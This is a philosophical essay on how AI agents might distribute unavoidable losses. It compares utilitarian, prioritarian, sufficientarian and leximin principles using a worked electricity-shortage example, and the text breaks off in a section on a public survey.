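# Which distributive principle AI agents should apply when losses are unavoidable

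## Unavoidable losses and the parties who may bear them

A distributive principle is a rule for sharing benefits or burdens among those they affect. Philosophers and economists developed the best-known ones with governments in mind, since governments tax, ration and compensate. AI agents, software systems that carry out multi-step tasks without a person approving each step, now face some of the same choices. The hard cases involve unavoidable losses, where every available option leaves at least one party worse off than before.

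Suppose a group of AI agents manages the electricity supply of three households during a shortage. Wellbeing means how well life goes for a household, on a scale that allows comparison between households. Household A starts at 10, B at 16 and C at 60. There is too little power to keep all three at these levels. The agents can carry out one of four plans.

| | A | B | C | Total wellbeing | Total loss |
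|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shortage | 10 | 16 | 60 | 86 | |
| Plan 1 | 5 | 14 | 60 | 79 | 7 |
| Plan 2 | 9 | 14 | 52 | 75 | 11 |
| Plan 3 | 2 | 16 | 60 | 78 | 8 |
| Plan 4 | 10 | 14 | 34 | 58 | 28 |

Plan 1 causes the smallest total loss, but it leaves A, which was worst off to begin with, at half its former level. Plan 4 avoids any loss to A by taking 26 from C.

Four principles for making such a choice recur in the literature, and each favours a different plan, so agents that agreed on every number in the table could still disagree about what to do. The utilitarian principle favours the highest total wellbeing, which is Plan 1. The prioritarian principle also adds up wellbeing but gives each unit more weight the worse off its holder is. With a moderate extra weight, it favours Plan 2. The sufficientarian principle is about parties having enough. It favours Plan 3 if "enough"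 lies somewhere between 14 and 16 and the aim is for as many households as possible to reach it. Leximin puts the worst-off party first and so favours Plan 4.

Software already makes decisions of this kind. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) describes public agencies that experiment with using predicted burglary risk to decide which neighbourhoods to send police to, and predicted risk of staying unemployed to decide which jobseekers to support. When the number of officers is fixed, sending a patrol to one district means taking it from another. The jobseeker case fits less closely, because someone refused a place on a programme misses a gain. It would involve a loss in the strict sense if the agency cut the programme and took away places that people already had. Engineers and philosophers have also debated how a self-driving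 car should distribute harm in a crash it cannot prevent.

Among AI agents, losses arise when a group misses its target. Whoever runs the group has to specify which agent must then retry, which one the system slows down or shuts off, and whose budget shrinks. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) calls this "consequence allocation" and observes that operators can set it in a single sentence of configuration.

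### Who can be a party

A party is anyone who may bear a loss. People are the clearest case, but an organisation can also be a party, although it loses resources first. A bakery without power loses its bread and a day's takings, and this affects wellbeing when it harms the owner, the staff or the customers.

It is harder to say whether AI agents bear losses of their own, because an agent usually works for a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Suppose each household has an agent that buys its electricity, and the operator throttles A's agent, so that it bids too late and A's heating goes off. A bears that loss, and counting it as the agent's too would count one harm twice. One test is to imagine that the operator had instantly replaced the throttled agent with another that worked as well as the original did before it was throttled. If nobody would then have lost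 anything, the whole loss was the principal's. Any remaining loss would have to be the agent's own.

AI systems can bear losses of their own only if they have wellbeing, which is an open question. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, includes among its reasons for caution in retiring old models that users may lose a model they value and that, "most speculatively", the models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences of their own. Anyone who takes the second possibility seriously still has to decide what counts as a single bearer of losses. An essay in Lawfare argues that, if anything associated with a language model has welfare, it is the instance rather than the underlying model. An instance begins when a user opens a conversation and ends when that conversation permanently ceases. On that view, a model holding a million conversations at once would involve a million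 possible bearers of welfare.

There is a practical reason to count only principals as parties for now. If every agent counted too, C could launch fifty agents and be counted fifty more times, and any rule that totals wellbeing would favor whoever could afford the most agents.

In *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources*, Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2011) apply welfare economics to "societies" of software agents and treat the choice of principle as a "technical design decision" rather than an ethical one. For agents that share an observation satellite which their owners funded jointly, they suggest focusing on the worst-off agent, because each owner should get a fair share. For agents trading online with few commitments to one another, they suggest using the utilitarian total as a measure of overall profit. These suggestions seem sensible, but the one for the satellite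 depends on what the owners owe one another, so the choice is still an ethical one when agents act for people.

### Wellbeing and resources

The numbers in the table measure wellbeing, but an agent can normally observe only resources, such as money, computing power or kilowatt-hours on a meter. Wellbeing is not proportional to resources, partly because extra resources tend to matter less the more one already has. If, for illustration, a household's wellbeing is the square root of the money it has to spend, the starting levels of 10, 16 and 60 correspond to 100, 256 and 3,600 units of money, so C is 36 times as rich as A but six times as well off.

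This can change the decision. On the same assumption, Plan 1 costs the households a total of 135 units of money, while Plan 3 costs only 96 because A has so little to lose. An agent told to minimise the total loss of money would choose Plan 3, while one told to minimise the total loss of wellbeing would choose Plan 1, leaving A at 5 instead of 2.

People also differ in what they can do with the same resources. If someone in household A depends on an electric oxygen machine, an hour without power harms A far more than its neighbours. The economist Amartya Sen made this point central to the theory of equality. *Equality of What?* (Sen, 1979) lists health, climate, location, working conditions, temperament and body size among the things that make needs vary. Sen was criticising the political philosopher John Rawls, who judged how well off people are by their share of "primary goods" such as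 liberties, income and wealth. On that measure, a disability does not make a person with an average income any worse off. Sen thought it a kind of fetishism to treat goods as the advantage itself, because advantage is a relation between persons and goods.

Rawls measured goods rather than satisfaction because he held that people are responsible for their own ends, and that someone who needs champagne to be as content as others are with beer has no claim to a larger income. Sen points out another weakness of measuring satisfaction. A disabled person with a sunny temperament or low expectations may report being as happy as anyone, so the measure would miss their need for help. Sen proposed looking at capabilities instead, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* explains as what people are able to do and be with the resources they have.

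In *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, Adler sorts theories of wellbeing into three families, according to whether they take wellbeing to consist in experiences such as pleasure and pain, in getting what one prefers, or in objective goods. The wellbeing number could represent any of these, and the four principles are compatible with each. Missing information, however, can prevent an agent from applying some of the principles. In *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023) recognise that the same loan is worth different amounts to people who can and cannot repay it, but they record only what each person gains or loses from a decision, not the person's overall level of wellbeing. An agent with only that information could find the plan with the least total loss, but it could not tell which household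 was worst off, and so could not apply the prioritarian principle or leximin to the households' overall wellbeing.

### Comparing one party's wellbeing with another's

The claim that A is worse off than C is an interpersonal comparison, and some economists deny that such comparisons mean anything. They argue that each person can rank outcomes for themselves, but that there is no common scale for comparing two people's welfare.

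If nothing fixes the size of A's units relative to the others', one could just as well multiply all of A's numbers by ten. A's own ranking of the plans would stay the same, as would the proportions between its losses. But the plan with the highest total would now be Plan 2 instead of Plan 1, and the plan whose worst-off household does best would be Plan 3 instead of Plan 4. Adler works through a similar example and concludes that every major rule of this kind fails without interpersonal comparisons, because its verdicts would depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

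The principles, however, need different comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes comparisons of levels, of units, and of position relative to a fixed zero point, which can serve as the line for having enough.

| Comparison | Example from the plans | Principle that relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Under Plan 1, A is worse off than B | Leximin |
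| Unit | Plan 2 costs C eight times what it costs A | Utilitarian |
| Zero point | Under Plan 3, B has enough and A does not | Sufficientarian, when it counts heads |
| All three | | Prioritarian |

The prioritarian principle is the most demanding because its weights depend on absolute levels. Adding 100 to every number in the example doesn't change the utilitarian or leximin choice. But if the prioritarian weighting takes the square root of each level, the same addition changes its choice from Plan 2 to Plan 1, since 105 and 160 are proportionally much closer than 5 and 60. So anyone who applies the principle has to define what a wellbeing of zero means.

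The best case for comparing people's well-being starts with people who are alike. Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, defend what they call the Same History Principle, which holds that two people with the same attributes (income, health, lifespan and so on) and the same preferences are equally well off. This is hard to deny, and anyone who accepts it has already accepted one comparison between persons. Comparing A and C, who differ in both attributes and preferences, takes further assumptions about how to weigh them, and Adler concedes that the choice of method is ethically contested. The principle is even less useful for comparing a household with an AI agent, since they have hardly any attributes in common.

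### Social welfare functions

Once each party has a wellbeing number, an outcome can be written as a list, such as (5, 14, 60) for Plan 1. A social welfare function is a rule that ranks these lists from best to worst. In Adler's procedure, the decision-maker describes each outcome by the attributes it gives to each person, converts those attributes into wellbeing numbers, and applies the rule to the resulting lists. A further step deals with uncertainty about which outcome will follow, but the household example doesn't need it because the agents know what each plan will bring about.

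Most such rules give each list a score. The utilitarian score is the sum of the numbers, and the prioritarian score is the sum of adjusted numbers. Leximin is an exception. As Adler and Norheim note in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, it compares two lists position by position, starting from the lowest number, and no single score captures the result.

All four principles share a condition called anonymity. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) defines it formally as the condition that two lists are equally good whenever one is a rearrangement of the other. So (5, 14, 60) is exactly as good as (14, 5, 60), and the agents may not favour B over A because B's owner built them. A consequence that is harder to accept is that a plan that left A at 60 and C at 5 would count as exactly as good as Plan 1, even though C would have lost 55 and A gained 50, because the ranking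 depends on where the parties end up and gives no separate weight to where they started.

The other condition, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is that an outcome is better if it is better for some and worse for none. A fifth plan ending at (5, 13, 60) would be worse than Plan 1 because it takes one more unit from B and benefits nobody. This is the strong form of the condition. The weak form requires only that an outcome be better when every party gains. Maximin, the simpler relative of leximin that considers only the lowest level, meets the weak form but not the strong one, since it ranks Plan 1 and the fifth plan equally. A sufficientarian rule that only counts how many parties are below the line also produces a tie whenever a change moves nobody across it, so it needs a tie-breaker to satisfy even the weak form.

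Neither condition decides the household case. Each of the four plans is better than each of the others for at least one household. Combining the conditions gives a stronger test, which Sen credits to the philosopher Patrick Suppes: sort every list from lowest to highest and compare the lists place by place. This test also rules out none of the four plans. The choice among them depends on how much a loss to one party counts against a loss to another, which the shared conditions don't specify.

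### What a normative reference is

People can use the principles to choose a plan or to judge a choice that agents have already made. Judging a choice requires a normative reference, which is a stated standard of good behaviour that people use to evaluate or train agents. It differs from a forecast of what agents will do and from their revealed preference, the ranking of outcomes that their actual choices imply. For this reason Chen, whose benchmark IABench-CA contains such a standard for groups of language models, calls it a "normative safety target". If agents depart from the standard, their behaviour does not prove it wrong, as it would a forecast.

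The same choice can be right or wrong depending on the standard used to judge it. If the agents choose Plan 2, they have chosen correctly by a prioritarian standard with moderate weights. By the utilitarian standard, they have lost 4 more units of wellbeing than necessary. By leximin, they have let the worst-off household fall one unit further than it had to, and by a count of households with enough, they have wrongly left B without enough. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that benchmarks are "normative artefacts" which encode trade-offs between values, and that nobody can measure how well a system meets an objective without first formalising the objective.

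A developer who scores agents only by total loss has thus adopted the utilitarian principle, perhaps without noticing. Agents later trained on this score would learn to leave C at 60 and let A fall to 5 in this shortage.

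## The utilitarian principle of least total loss

A utilitarian agent carries out Plan 1 because it leaves the households with a total wellbeing of 79, compared with 75, 78 and 58 under the other plans. The households start from the same total under every plan, so the plan with the highest final total also has the smallest total loss.

The sum of wellbeing does not depend on who holds it. Moving from Plan 1 to Plan 2 would spare A a loss of 4 but make C lose 8. The agent declines because 8 is more than 4, even though A is at 5 and C at 60. The principle can also favour A. Moving from Plan 3 to Plan 1 spares A a loss of 3 and makes B lose only 2, so the agent makes that move, although it drops B below a threshold that B would otherwise have cleared.

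Jeremy Bentham, who popularized utilitarianism, told readers to sum an act's good and bad tendencies over everyone it affects. But as Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, he gave no reason for summing them rather than combining them some other way. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi gave two arguments for summing, which are still the best case for the principle.

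### Choosing without knowing who one will be

Harsanyi sketched the first argument in two pages, in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953). Imagine an observer who has to choose one of the four plans and will then live as one of the households, with an equal chance of being each. The argument has three premises:

- The morally better option is the one this observer would prefer.
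- The observer follows expected utility theory, which means giving each outcome a number, called its utility, and ranking gambles by the average of those numbers, weighted by their probabilities.
- When the observer imagines being A, it is with A's tastes and A's attitude to risk. Harsanyi spelled this premise out only in later work.

If the observer's utilities equal the wellbeing numbers, the average is 26.3 for Plan 1, 25 for Plan 2, 26 for Plan 3 and 19.3 for Plan 4. These averages are the totals divided by three, so the observer ranks the plans in the same order as a utilitarian.

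Critics have attacked the first two premises. Rawls used a similar device but did not let the people behind the "veil of ignorance" assign probabilities, and he arrived at a rule that protects the worst-off. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree more about moral ideals than about decision theory. On his reading, Harsanyi's equal chances express impersonality, while Rawls also wanted to model autonomy and reciprocity. Buchak, in *Taking Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, keeps the veil but changes the rule for taking risks, which gives more weight to whoever is relatively worse off.

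### The argument from unanimity

The second argument does not use the imaginary observer. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), Harsanyi assumed that each person's ranking of risky prospects and the moral ranking both obey expected utility theory. He also assumed that one prospect is morally better than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, and that two prospects are morally equal if they are equally good for everyone. Economists call this condition ex ante Pareto because it applies the Pareto condition to people's prospects before the outcome is known. Harsanyi proved that, under these assumptions, the moral ranking must follow a weighted sum of individual utilities.

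Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show where the addition comes from by comparing two gambles. In a power shortage, for example, agents might toss a coin to decide whether A's heater and B's freezer stay on. In the first gamble, both stay on if the coin lands heads and neither does if it lands tails. In the second, only the heater stays on if it lands heads and only the freezer if it lands tails.

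For A, each gamble is a 50% chance of heat. For B, each is a 50% chance of a working freezer. Since neither household has any reason to prefer one gamble to the other, ex ante Pareto makes them equally good. Now give the outcome in which neither appliance runs a moral value of zero. By expected utility theory, the first gamble is worth half the value of saving both appliances, and the second is worth half the value of saving the heater plus half the value of saving the freezer. Hence:

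value of saving both = value of saving the heater + value of saving the freezer

When a choice affects only A, the moral ranking of the options must match A's own ranking, so the moral value of anything A might receive is proportional to A's utility for it. Each household's utility must then be given a weight. If wellbeing is comparable between people, these weights are equal under the anonymity condition, by which swapping two people's levels of wellbeing makes no moral difference.

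The two gambles do differ in how equal their outcomes are. After the first, A and B either both have power or both go without, while after the second, only one of them has power. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself will prefer the first gamble and reject ex ante Pareto. But agents who reject ex ante Pareto may sometimes have to impose a gamble that every household would vote against. Other critics, following the economist Peter Diamond, deny that the moral ranking must obey expected utility theory, since the theory gives no weight to the fairness of drawing lots.

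### Utility and wellbeing

Even if every premise is true, Harsanyi's argument supports only maximizing a sum of utilities, which are numbers derived from people's attitudes to gambles. Sen objected that these numbers need not measure wellbeing. Suppose Harsanyi's observer is cautious and values each level of wellbeing at its square root. The average utility is then 4.57 for Plan 1 and 4.65 for Plan 2, so the observer chooses Plan 2. The argument's premises all still hold, and they lead the observer to the prioritarian principle.

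Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept Sen's point. They say that reaching utilitarianism also requires assuming that people should be neutral about risks to their own wellbeing. A coin toss between 32 and 0 would then have to be exactly as good for B as staying at 16. This is implausible at first sight, as the philosopher John Broome acknowledges, though he otherwise champions Harsanyi's work. The theorem does establish a link between risk and inequality. Anyone who thinks it is correct to be cautious about one's own wellbeing should also give extra weight to the worse off.

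Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether "wellbeing" had an exact meaning before decision theory. People could say that one life went better than another, but perhaps not precisely how much better. If so, defining the amounts by people's attitudes to gambles fills a gap without contradicting what Bentham meant.

This defence helps only agents whose wellbeing numbers come from such gambles. Health economists use other methods too, such as asking people how many years in poor health are as good as one year in good health. An agent that took its numbers from those answers could not rely on Harsanyi's theorem to justify adding the numbers up.

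### Why the least total loss often spares the poor

When the loss is financial, the utilitarian principle tends to favour the poor, because a unit of money usually matters less to the rich. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility.

The economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth applied this principle to taxation in *The Pure Theory of Taxation* (1897, reprinted in 1958). He treated a tax as a sacrifice and argued that governments should make the total sacrifice as small as possible. Suppose again that household A has 100, B has 256 and C has 3,600, and that each household's wellbeing is the square root of its money. A government must raise 60.

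| Who pays the 60 | Total loss of wellbeing |
|---|---|
| A pays it all | 3.68 |
| Each household pays 20 | 1.86 |
| Each pays the same share of its money | 0.65 |
| C pays it all | 0.50 |

Taxing only the richest household, C, causes the smallest sacrifice. With a larger levy, C would pay until it was no richer than B, and the two would then split the rest equally. If the levy were 3,500, C would first pay 3,344, leaving it with 256, the same as B. B and C would then pay 78 each, and A would pay nothing. Edgeworth stopped short of applying this principle in full, partly because taxes on that scale would discourage people from producing the wealth to be taxed. Harsanyi (1985) likewise valued economic equality only as a means to greater total wellbeing, and favoured moderate redistribution that preserved incentives.

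In this tax example, the prioritarian principle and leximin would give the same answer as the utilitarian principle. They give different answers about the household plans because protecting A is expensive there. On the square-root assumption, Plan 2 takes 896 units of money from C to save A 56, or sixteen units for every one saved. The utilitarian principle would have favoured sparing A the same loss if it had cost C less than 464 units.

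### When the least total loss falls on the poor

The result can reverse without any waste of this kind if a poorer party would lose less wellbeing. Suppose the agents must disconnect one household for an evening. C has a full freezer and a home office and would lose 3 units of wellbeing. A owns little that runs on electricity and would lose 2. Disconnecting A causes the least total loss because A is poor and so has less to lose.

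Careless measurement makes this worse. A would pay at most 19 units of money to avoid losing one unit of wellbeing, while C would pay up to 119. An agent that measured harm by what people would pay to avoid it would therefore count C's wellbeing about six times as heavily as A's. This is a mistake by utilitarian standards too, but it is easy to make because bids and prices are much easier to observe than wellbeing.

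A poorer party may also get less wellbeing out of the same resources. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer (2004) examine this case in *Impartiality, Solidarity, and Priority in the Theory of Justice*, using Harsanyi's observer. Andrea and Bob are to share one unit of wealth. Bob has a disability and always needs twice as much wealth as Andrea to be equally well off. The observer, who has an equal chance of becoming either of them, must choose Andrea's share, *W*.

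Harsanyi had not given the observer any means of comparing Andrea's wellbeing with Bob's, so Moreno-Ternero and Roemer add one. The observer cares only about how well off each person would be. Bob's share of 1 − *W* does him as much good as half that amount would do Andrea. If both are neutral about risk, the observer's expected utility is

½ × *W* + ½ × (1 − *W*)/2 = ¼ + *W*/4

This rises with *W*, so the observer gives everything to Andrea and nothing to Bob.

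The same reasoning applies to losses. If Andrea and Bob hold 50 units each and must give up 30 between them, taking all 30 from Andrea lowers total wellbeing by 30, while taking them all from Bob lowers it by 15. A utilitarian would therefore take them from Bob, who was already worse off, leaving him with a wellbeing of 10 and Andrea with 50.

Andrea's share shrinks gradually as people become more cautious about risk. If utility is the square root of wealth, Andrea gets two thirds and Bob one third. Logarithmic utility, which represents more caution, gives them equal wealth, and Bob gets more than Andrea only if people are even more cautious than that. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer doubt that people are so cautious, given how often they take risks with their lives. They also prove that the completed model works only if everyone has the same attitude to risk when outcomes are measured in wellbeing.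 Otherwise the observer cannot both share each person's attitude to gambles and care only about how well off each person is.

Moreno-Ternero and Roemer (2008), in *The Veil of Ignorance Violates Priority*, conclude that the veil should be rejected as a way of finding out what justice requires. But their test is demanding, because it requires that Bob receive at least as much wealth as Andrea. A mildly prioritarian rule would fail it too, since maximizing the sum of the square roots of their wellbeing also gives Andrea two thirds. They concede that the result would be less disturbing if Bob needed more because of a taste for expensive wine.

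Disability has this effect only when the resource would do the disabled person less good than it would do someone else. If someone in household A relies on an oxygen machine, by contrast, the utilitarian principle would keep it running before almost anything else.

### The separateness of persons

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that utilitarians reach such results because they extend the way one person weighs losses against gains to a whole society, and so fail to take seriously the distinction between persons. A sensible person will accept a painful hour at the dentist to avoid worse pain later, and that same person gets the benefit. Under Plan 1, A loses 5 to spare C the loss of 8 that Plan 2 would bring, and A gets nothing in return.

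The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He wrote that there is no social entity that undergoes a sacrifice for its own greater good, only different people with their own lives, and that when one of them is used for the benefit of others, only the others benefit. This objection applies directly to Harsanyi's observer, who treats the lives of A, B and C as three possible futures of a single person.

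Utilitarians can reply that Harsanyi's second argument involves no such merging. It makes the moral ranking depend only on what is good for each individual, and Harsanyi said this left no room for the separate interests of a "superindividual state". Utilitarians can use the total in the household table to rank plans without believing that a larger being enjoys it.

They can also point out that, when losses are unavoidable, every plan burdens someone for another's sake. Plan 4 takes 26 from C so that A loses nothing, and C gets no more in return than A does under Plan 1. This reply seems right. Rawls and Nozick drew opposite lessons from the separateness of persons. Rawls wanted institutions to benefit the worst-off, while Nozick opposed taking from anyone for the sake of others, which would count against Plan 4 if C owned the electricity. The objection therefore doesn't identify a better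 plan, though it is still a reason to doubt that a larger total is enough to justify A's loss.

### Many small losses against one grave loss

The objection is strongest when many small losses add up to more than one large loss. Suppose the agents can keep A's heating on only by dimming the lights in other homes. Without heating, A would lose all 10 of its units of wellbeing. With dimmed lights, each of the other homes would lose a thousandth of a unit. If there are 5,000 other homes, the total loss from dimming is 5 units, so the utilitarian agent keeps A's heating on. If there are 20,000, the total is 20 units, so the agent cuts off A's heating to avoid dimming the other homes' lights.

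The philosopher T. M. Scanlon described a well-known case of this kind in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room and is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing Jones at once would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon held that the station must rescue Jones however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as Jones's.

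Some utilitarians object that a drop in voltage across 20,000 real homes would probably stop somebody's medical equipment, so the small losses would include a few grave ones. But this objection only changes the example. Others accept the conclusion and argue that everyone else accepts it in practice. Alastair Norcross, in *Comparing Harms* (1997), observed that a lower speed limit would save lives while slightly inconveniencing each of a great many drivers, and that most people do not think governments are obliged to impose one.

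Harsanyi's premises suggest a further reply. Suppose nobody yet knows which of 20,000 homes will lose its heating. Each household faces a choice between losing a thousandth of a unit for certain and a 1 in 20,000 chance of losing 10 units, which is an expected loss of only half a thousandth. If the households are risk-neutral, they all prefer to take the chance, and ex ante Pareto requires the agents to let them. Anyone who still insists on dimming the lights must either overrule every household or explain why it matters so much that the agents know who the victim is. Scanlon's defenders can say that it matters because, once the victim is known, one household has a serious complaint and the others have trivial ones.

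A compromise, limited aggregation, is to add up losses only when they are serious enough relative to the gravest loss at stake. Alex Voorhoeve defended a view of this kind in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). On such a view, many broken legs might together outweigh one death, but no number of headaches would.

Critics think such limits are unstable because they can rank options in a circle. Suppose that a loss is serious enough to count if it is at least half as large as the one it competes with. Then three households losing 5 each are worse than one household losing 10, because 5 is large enough to count and 15 is more than 10. By the same reasoning, nine households losing 2.5 each are worse than the three. Each further step triples the number of households and halves the loss, and each is worse than the one before. After fourteen steps, about 4.8 million households lose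 roughly 0.0006 each. Yet on the limited view, the single loss of 10 is worse than these 4.8 million losses, because each of those is too small to count against it. An agent that compared all fifteen options in pairs would therefore find a better option than whichever one it chose.

Voorhoeve answers that the strength of a claim to be counted depends on which other claims are present, so agents should not choose among fifteen options by comparing them two at a time. This breaks the circle, but it means that adding an option nobody takes can change which of the others is right. That is a serious problem for software that generates its own list of options, because who bears the loss could depend on how long the software searched. The utilitarian principle avoids this problem because each option's total loss doesn't depend on the alternatives. With 20,000 homes on the network, it leaves A without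 heating.

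## The prioritarian principle of extra weight for the worse off

A prioritarian agent with moderate weights carries out Plan 2. It accepts a total loss of 11 instead of 7 because Plan 2 spares A a loss of 4, and a loss matters more when it falls on someone as badly off as A. The best-known statement of this idea is the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit 1995), which defined the Priority View as the claim that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. The same goes for sparing them losses.

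"Worse off" here means at a lower absolute level. Parfit compared this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if nobody else were lower down. Similarly, a loss to A matters as much as it does because A is at 10, and would matter just as much if C were at 11 or did not exist.

Utilitarians favour the badly off only when resources do them more good. Parfit claims that an extra unit of wellbeing itself adds less moral value the better off the recipient is. So a prioritarian has some reason to favour the worse-off party even when that party would benefit less.

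Parfit began with an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy child and one disabled child, and can move the family either to a city, where the disabled child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the disabled child and called this an egalitarian decision. Parfit suspected that Nagel would think it just as urgent to help if the child had no healthier sibling, in which case the reason for helping would have nothing to do with equality.

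### Levelling down

Priority and equality differ when a change makes people more equal without helping anyone. Kuppler and colleagues compare two allocations, (1, 10) and (1, 1). Someone who cared only about equality would choose (1, 1), although it takes nine units from one person without helping the other.

Few egalitarians care only about equality, and most would call (1, 1) worse overall. But anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to say that (1, 1) is better in one respect. Parfit called this the levelling-down objection. In his example, blinding everyone who can see would be better in one respect on this view, even though it would do nothing for the blind.

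Some egalitarians accept this. Larry Temkin, whom Parfit quotes, agrees that a world where only some people are blind is in some respect worse than one where everyone is blind, but denies that anyone should be blinded. Parfit thought the objection had great force but was not decisive.

Prioritarians avoid the levelling-down objection. They give every unit of wellbeing some positive weight, so a loss that helps nobody always makes things worse. If the agents carried out Plan 1 and then cut B and C down to A's level of 5, they would destroy 64 units of wellbeing, and a prioritarian would see nothing good in it.

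Egalitarians can also avoid the levelling-down objection by objecting to inequality only when it results from injustice. Parfit illustrated a drawback of this view with two equally large populations on either side of an ocean that nobody has crossed, one at a wellbeing of 100 and the other at 200. Nobody has wronged anybody, so these egalitarians cannot say that it would be better if everyone were at 140. Prioritarians can say so if they give enough extra weight to the worse off.

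### The formula

Economists had written down a formula of this kind two decades before Parfit's lecture. Otsuka and Voorhoeve, in *Equality versus Priority*, trace it to Serge-Christophe Kolm (1969) and Anthony Atkinson (1970), who independently proposed adding up people's incomes after giving each extra unit less value the richer its holder is. Sen argued in 1973 for applying the weights to wellbeing instead. The usual version, which economists call isoelastic, tells agents to maximise

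the sum of *w*^(1−η)/(1−η), or the sum of ln *w* when η = 1

where *w* is each party's wellbeing and η, the priority parameter, is zero or more. A small gain or loss at level *w* then has a weight of 1/*w*^η, so doubling someone's wellbeing divides the weight by 2^η. When η is 0, every weight is 1 and the formula is utilitarian.

When η is 0.5, the formula equals twice the sum of the square roots, so the agents can compare the plans by that sum.

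| | √A | √B | √C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 2.24 | 3.74 | 7.75 | 13.72 |
| Plan 2 | 3.00 | 3.74 | 7.21 | 13.95 |
| Plan 3 | 1.41 | 4.00 | 7.75 | 13.16 |
| Plan 4 | 3.16 | 3.74 | 5.83 | 12.73 |

Plan 2 is better on the prioritarian principle. Moving from Plan 1 to Plan 2 raises the square root for A by 0.76 and lowers it for C by 0.53, even though the move takes twice as many units from C as it saves for A.

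B is at 14 under both plans, so B's wellbeing doesn't affect the comparison. The value of a change for one party doesn't depend on how anyone else fares, a property philosophers call separability. This is useful for software because an agent comparing two plans needs to know the wellbeing of only the parties the choice affects.

### Between the utilitarian principle and leximin

Raising η moves the agents' choice from the utilitarian plan towards the leximin one.

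| η | Weight of a unit at 10, compared with a unit at 60 | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Plan 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | Plan 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | Plan 2 |
| 1 | 6 | Plan 2 |
| 2 | 36 | Plan 4 |

Prioritarian agents switch from Plan 1 to Plan 2 when η reaches about 0.33, and from Plan 2 to Plan 4 at about 1.94. For any fixed list of plans, they choose as leximin agents would once η is above some value. *Prioritarianism* (Agmon and Hitchens, 2019) describes utilitarianism as one limiting case of the view and something like maximin as the other.

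No value of η leads to choosing Plan 3, because Plan 1 reduces A's loss by more than it increases B's, and A is the poorer of the two.

High values of η are more extreme than they look. When η is 2, A's drop from 10 to 9 counts for more than C's drop to 90 from any higher level, even a million. This is because the formula caps the value it assigns to any one party when η is greater than 1. Anyone who thinks a large enough loss to the well-off, however well off they remain, can outweigh a small loss to the badly off should therefore keep η at 1 or below.

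The principle also reduces the problem of many small losses but doesn't remove it. Utilitarian agents cut off A's heating, even though A would lose all 10 units, once keeping it on would mean dimming the lights in more than 10,000 other homes. If those homes are at 16, like B, prioritarian agents with an η of 0.5 keep A's heating on until that would dim the lights in about 25,300 of them. With an η of 1 or more, the agents would never let A's wellbeing fall to zero, but only because the formula treats zero as infinitely bad. If losing the heating left A at 1 instead, agents with an η of 1 would cut it off to keep the lights from dimming in about 36,800 homes.

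### Thought experiments about leaky transfers

One way to choose η is to ask how much waste is acceptable when helping the worse off. In *Equality and Efficiency* (1975), the economist Arthur Okun imagined carrying money from rich to poor in a leaky bucket and asked readers how much could leak before they would stop. Adler asks the same question about wellbeing instead of money.

Suppose an agent can take a little wellbeing from C, whose level is 60, and pass part of it to A, whose level is 10. With an η of 0.5, the transfer is worthwhile if at least 41% reaches A. The threshold falls to 17% with an η of 1 and to 3% with an η of 2. Someone who would accept losing up to half of the amount transferred has an η of about 0.39.

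A single answer is not very reliable, but it can be checked against a second. If the same person would also accept losing up to half of a transfer from someone at 60 to someone at 30, that answer implies an η of 1. If the formula is right, the two answers can't both be correct, so the person has to revise one or give up the formula.

The same question arises with the household plans. Moving from Plan 1 to Plan 2 takes 8 from C to spare A 4, so half leaks away. Moving from Plan 2 to Plan 4 takes 18 from C to spare A 1, so 94% leaks away. I suspect most people would accept the first move and reject the second, which corresponds to a value of η between 0.33 and 1.94.

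Judgements about well-known moral examples also set lower limits on η. In Otsuka and Voorhoeve's figures for Nagel's case, the healthy child would be at 60 and the disabled child at 39 in the city, compared with 70 and 30 in the suburb. Choosing the city requires an η of only about 0.17. Preferring 140 for everyone to a world split between 100 and 200 requires about 1.2. Someone who shares both judgements therefore needs an η of at least 1.2, which still leads to Plan 2.

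### Asking the public

Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, surveyed a representative sample of 2,068 UK adults through the polling company YouGov in August 2025. Respondents first rated their own life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and saw how the rest of the population had answered. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how important it is to help someone move up one point from each level between 3 and 9, with the importance of moving from 2 to 3 fixed at 100.

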